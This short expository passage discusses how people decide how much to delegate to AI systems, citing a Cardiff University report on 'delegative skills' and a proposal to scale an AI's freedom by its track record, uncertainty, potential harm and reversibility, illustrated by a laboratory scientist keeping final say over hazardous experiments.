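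People who can neither prove a machine right nor replay the situation freely have to decide how much to leave to it. Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023) calls doing this well "delegative skills" and argues that they become more important as AI improves. King would let the amount of freedom depend on how well the system has performed, how uncertain its conclusions are, how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. A laboratory scientist might let an AI choose routine experiments but keep the final say over hazardous or irreversible ones. The scientist can often tell whether a mistake could be corrected, even though they may not know whether a proposed experiment is the best one.
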